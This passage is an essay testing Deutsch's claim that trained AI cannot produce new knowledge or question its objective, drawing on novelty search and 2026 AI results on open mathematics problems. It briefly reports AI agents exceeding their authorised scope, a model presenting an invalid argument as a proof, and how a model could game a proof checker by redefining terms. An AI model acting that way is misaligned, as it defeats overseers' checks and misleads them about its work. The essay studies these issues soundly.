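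Deutsch wrote in 2019 that no AI could imitate new and complex behaviour as our ancestors did. He could argue that pretraining rewards a model for reproducing text without requiring it to understand what the writer meant. This may be true, but it is an objection to the kind of imitation, not to the fixed objective.

The analogy is also limited because natural selection affects thoughts only indirectly, through survival and reproduction, and leaves most of what a person believes to be learned during her life. Gradient descent adjusts the whole network in response to its outputs. If a model lost reward whenever it objected to its task, training could weaken its tendency to object within days. Natural selection has no comparable way to change a person's decision to stay childless.

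Natural selection's criterion is also less fixed than a training objective. Which genes do well depends on the climate, predators and what other people do, and no formula specifies the result in advance. Self-play comes closer to this than pretraining does, because the opponent changes even though the rule for winning doesn't.

People and models also differ in memory. A person who abandons a goal usually remembers her reasons the next day. Developers often keep a model's weights fixed after release, so a conclusion the model reaches in one conversation doesn't affect the next unless the system can save notes or the developers train it further. But while the weights are fixed, the training objective can't alter the model's reasoning, much as natural selection can't alter a person's thoughts as she has them.

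The human case is therefore a counterexample to the claim that no process with a fixed criterion can produce something that questions that criterion. It doesn't show that gradient descent will produce such a thing, and one success after billions of years of evolution gives us little evidence of how likely that is.

### Disobedience and criticism

Deutsch often uses disobedience as a sign of thought, and he proposes that developers aim for a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", or DATA. But a system can disobey without criticising anything, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. A system can also criticise an objective and still pursue it, just as an employee may explain why a sales target is harmful and then meet it because her manager has the final say.

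A person may also examine a standard and decide to keep it. Deutsch allows for this, since he says an AGI threatened with punishment might comply or rebel. His argument requires only that the system be able to choose, so an obedient system could meet that requirement.

Criticism is distinctive because it responds to reasons. If a chess player gives up a winning attack to play a more interesting move, then learns that her team needs the point, she may go back to playing for a win. A program that makes the same move because of a bug will make it whatever anyone tells it. AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, but this alone doesn't show that they questioned a standard, because an agent can break a rule to do better at its existing task.

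The difference between criticizing an objective and disobeying it also matters for safety. Developers might want a model that flags a harmful objective but does not replace it without their approval.

### Searching without a fixed target

Some researchers have tried to do without a target altogether. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which they set out at length in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps the candidates that come closest to a goal and makes altered copies of them. Novelty search keeps those that behave most differently from earlier ones. The score of a candidate x is

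novelty(x) = (sum of distances from x to its k nearest neighbours) / k,

where the neighbours are other behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes, using a robot's final position as its behaviour. A maze can be deceptive if a dead end lies close to the exit. Rewarding robots for getting near the exit then leads them into the dead end, and backing out lowers their score. Novelty search avoids this because stopping in the dead end is no longer new once many robots have done it. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away scores their average, 2, while one in an unexplored corridor with neighbours at 8, 9 and 10 units scores 9. In a deceptive maze, novelty search usually found the exit, while rewarding robots for getting near it usually failed.

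"Be novel" is still a fixed objective in the sense used here, because the system can't change the formula. But what earns a high score keeps changing as the archive grows. The designers influence the search mainly through their measure of distance. If that measure counts only final positions, the search can't rank an elegant route above a clumsy one that ends in the same place. In a large space, it may also spend time on differences that nobody cares about.

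In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues tried to define more precisely what such a search should produce. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products are novel if later ones become harder to predict from what the observer has seen up to a given time, and learnable if seeing more of the history makes them easier to predict. Television static is unpredictable, but seeing more of it never makes it easier to predict, so it doesn't qualify. A series of new theorems could qualify if studying the earlier ones helped someone follow the later ones.

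A system can meet this definition of open-endedness without questioning its objective. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended within the narrow domain of Go, although its objective was always to win. Their definition also depends on the observer, who decides which features of the system's products matter. Open-endedness is therefore mainly relevant to confinement, because it concerns whether a system can keep producing things that are new to us, not whether it can reject its goal.

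Later systems have models do more of the designer's work. OMNI-EPIC (2024) has language models write new tasks for a learning agent and judge which are interesting, so people don't have to define a distance between behaviours. Those judgements still come from a model trained on human text. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions, including weaker ones that may lead to better ones. It can change how it works, but it still compares versions by their scores on fixed programming tests.

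Developers could go further and let a system revise its measure of what is interesting. Some rule would then have to govern the revisions, and if the system could revise that rule too, another rule would have to govern those changes. Deutsch can't object to every unchanging rule, since any program has some. He would have to show that no idea these systems come up with could change what they are trying to do, as a person's ideas can.

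## New mathematical and scientific results as a test of the argument

If a trained system solved a problem that nobody had solved before, that would be strong evidence against confinement, whether or not the system can question its objective. It can't have copied the answer, but it may have copied its methods, so the strength of the evidence depends on what is new in the solution.

Mathematics now has many such cases. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. By late November, AI companies had claimed solutions to hundreds of open problems.

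### What has to be checked

A claimed solution first has to be correct. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to trust the model. But a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The solution also has to be independent of earlier work. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. But according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing research that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, had missed. Bloom listed a problem as open on the site if he didn't know of a solution.

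Unpublished work is harder to rule out. In September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already getting close to a solution, with help from AI tools including OpenAI's chatbot. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that they allege OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denies this.

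OpenAI says it began its attempt after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous problems that includes Navier–Stokes. Even if the model saw none of their work, the rumours were useful because they suggested that a large search might succeed.

It also matters how much people and repeated attempts contributed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with the mathematical arguments for ten results published in August 2026, and says that staff helped write the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean. But if a company announces only its successes, outsiders can't tell whether its model solves half the problems it attempts or one in a thousand.

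### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

The research organisation Epoch AI designed a test that avoids most of these difficulties. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the problems still open on his site in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and required that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help.

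GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. It succeeded in all six attempts at one conjecture, all four at another, and one of three at each of two others. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. The benchmark run cost about $10,000 per solution, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five solutions.

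The oldest of the five conjectures, which Erdős made in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best earlier construction, the largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works. In some very large sets, the largest number is below 1% of 2ⁿ, and the same is true for any smaller percentage.

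Another problem concerns how many different prime numbers must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers. In 1934, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the count grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, this raises the guaranteed count from about 14 to 1,000.

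Astra's proof of the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture is short enough to outline. A graph consists of points and edges joining some of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. For k = 3, the only tree is a path of two edges, and a graph with more than n/2 edges must contain one because at least two of its edges share a point.

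To prove the general case, list the points in every possible order and, for each order, count the points joined to the first one. If the graph has m edges, these counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!. Astra's proof shows by induction that if the graph lacks some tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Then

2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

A graph with more edges must therefore contain the tree. The counting is routine, so any new idea must be in the induction.

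None of the tested models could have learned these solutions in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists June 2026 as the models' latest published knowledge cutoff, before anyone had solved any of the problems. Two of the five results also contradict what Erdős expected. A model that merely reproduced the prevailing opinion in its training text would probably have agreed with him. But the task was to find either a proof or a disproof, so Astra didn't have to think of doubting him on its own.

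These results refute any version of confinement under which a model can only reproduce solutions it has seen. They are less decisive about the testable version, because Adamczewski and Bloom did not test what Astra's base model could already do. I doubt that a model straight from pretraining could work usefully on a proof for 15 hours, but nobody has shown that it could not have produced the individual ideas.

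### What proposes and what rejects

In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, a model proposes a proof, and a program called Comparator makes the final decision to accept or reject it. The two run in separate isolated environments. The model has access to Lean, other mathematical software and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It can write partial proofs, run them through Lean and revise them.

Comparator guards against cheating by accepting a submission only if it proves exactly the required statement, uses the original definitions and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Without the check on definitions, a model could redefine "tree" so that the Erdős–Sós conjecture became trivially true. Comparator then rechecks the whole proof. It is thus an external signal, like the rules of chess.

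But Lean and Comparator can't show that a series of valid steps leads nowhere, even though they can show that a step doesn't follow. The model has to detect the dead end and try something else. A successful attempt of 15 hours probably includes many decisions to change approach, which would be self-criticism on the functional reading. To measure how well the model makes these decisions, researchers would also have to count the promising approaches it abandoned.

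The checker verifies a proof of the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which an AI agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The nine statements came from seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved only four. For one of the other three, it had proved a variant of the problem, and for another, the answer depended on the meaning of "density". For the 68 conjectures, Bloom chose among existing formal statements or reviewed new ones himself.

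### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. They came from the unreleased model that had produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

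OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the collection covers about 9% of them. This is not quite a success rate, because the company published only the results it considered significant. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that almost all of the published results came from one agent and one prompt. If that is right, people contributed little to most of the individual arguments. Outsiders can check only part of this claim, because OpenAI had released the prompts for just ten results, according to Leech and colleagues.

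About 42% of the results (roughly 156) came with a complete proof in Lean. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other results depend on ordinary checking, and some have already failed it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in the two that relied on it. OpenAI also corrected 14 other manuscripts.

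Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, its internal audit found them, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals. Either way, the model had presented an invalid argument as a proof, and the correction came only after publication.

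Independent review was still incomplete in late November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Epoch AI's count is more encouraging, with 17 of Bloom's 68 problems solved by people and AI systems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's collection. Bloom picked the problems before OpenAI published anything about them, so the company could not have chosen them to suit its model.

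A valid Lean proof can still leave doubt about the model's written argument. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the proof in the paper still needs checking.

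The same article reports that in October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof from outsiders while five physicists decided what to do with it. Until others have examined it, the announcement adds little to the evidence against confinement.

Models can also help check one another, but their assessments need checking too. When a mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the collection, the model described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". This criticism is useful if the result is wrong, but otherwise it is a false alarm about work the model may not have understood.

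### Whether the methods are new

A proof can be correct and independent of earlier solutions without containing a new idea. According to Scientific American, originality is even harder to judge than correctness. The magazine quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto: "Nothing in math is totally without precedent."

Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for a few, including the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of many papers and partial results, and calls their solution a watershed. Of the five problems that Astra resolved in Epoch AI's attempts, he finds the proof of Erdős–Sós "surprisingly short and elegant". He thinks the most difficult of the five was about how many edges a graph can have before it must contain a given smaller graph, and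 says mathematicians will need time to work out how the result relates to existing research.

Other mathematicians disagree about the value of the new results, partly because many are hard to read. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that extracting any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof had been very difficult. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts "AI slop", while Michael Douglas of Harvard said their release began a new era for mathematics. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, thought the result on the Riemann hypothesis would have won a human a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. His comment is about the result's importance, and an important result can come from a familiar method.

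Later results may provide better evidence of new methods. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic expressions a computer can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many recent results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (multidimensional arrays of numbers), and suggests that AI is creating general mathematical tools. The article found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. If such a review confirms that the framework is new, it will be hard to argue that the models only finished work that people had nearly completed.

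Much of human mathematics recombines familiar techniques, as defenders of confinement can still say the models did. A version of confinement that allows for a proof experts had sought for 60 years has the same weakness as one that allows for AlphaZero.

The repeated solutions also show that separate attempts by one model can differ in ways that matter. Astra's six solutions to one problem contained three distinct arguments, and so did its four solutions to the problem about primes. The three arguments about primes proved growth rates of n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), which for a million numbers give about 6, 100 and 1,000, again ignoring constant factors. However, on a first examination, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that Astra's two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture were essentially the same.

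Agreement between models from different companies is harder to interpret. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may have reached VP ≠ VNP by similar routes because their training gave them similar tendencies, or because few routes exist. A proof checker would accept a correct proof in either case. No such check exists when two models propose the same explanation of a historical event or the same direction for research, and they may agree only because they were trained on the same texts.

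### Research without a proof checker

Outside mathematics, researchers often lack a tool like Lean that can reject weak work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results, and the agents had not recognised that their work fell short of that standard. Two projects are too few to show how often this happens.

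The question of independence also arises in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the case is weak evidence that a model can get beyond what people have told it, even if the discovery is real and Claude's help was useful.

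Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to train a model to judge research ideas. They formed about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. The model read the title and abstract of each paper and predicted which had more citations. Training used GRPO to reward correct predictions. The accuracy of a model with 30 billion weights rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On papers from 2025, newer than the training data, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%.

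Part of the gain may come from consistency, because the score requires the judge to give the same answer when the two papers swap places. One small model started at 5.3%, far below the 50% that guessing would achieve without this requirement, so it had probably been choosing by position. A model can gain many points just by no longer doing so.

The researchers then used the judge to train a second model, which proposes follow-up ideas to a given paper. It writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. In one example, the model was given the "invisible leash" study by Wu and colleagues and proposed rewarding attempts that depart from the base model's most likely paths but still look promising.

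That is a sensible suggestion, but the judge only predicts which idea will be more influential, without running an experiment to find out whether it works. Citations add information from outside the model, since thousands of researchers decide what to cite. But researchers also cite fashionable work, and if a whole field shares a mistake, its citations may favour papers that repeat it. A model trained this way could learn to spot ideas that researchers will welcome and still be poor at spotting those that would show their field to be wrong.

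Solving a problem is also different from choosing one. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their test measures only problem solving, and they cite Litt's remark that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) is often much harder than proving it. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its own problems. Infobae reports that they doubt anyone at the company would have thought of certain questions in the October collection, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, how the model decided that those questions were worth answering would still matter.
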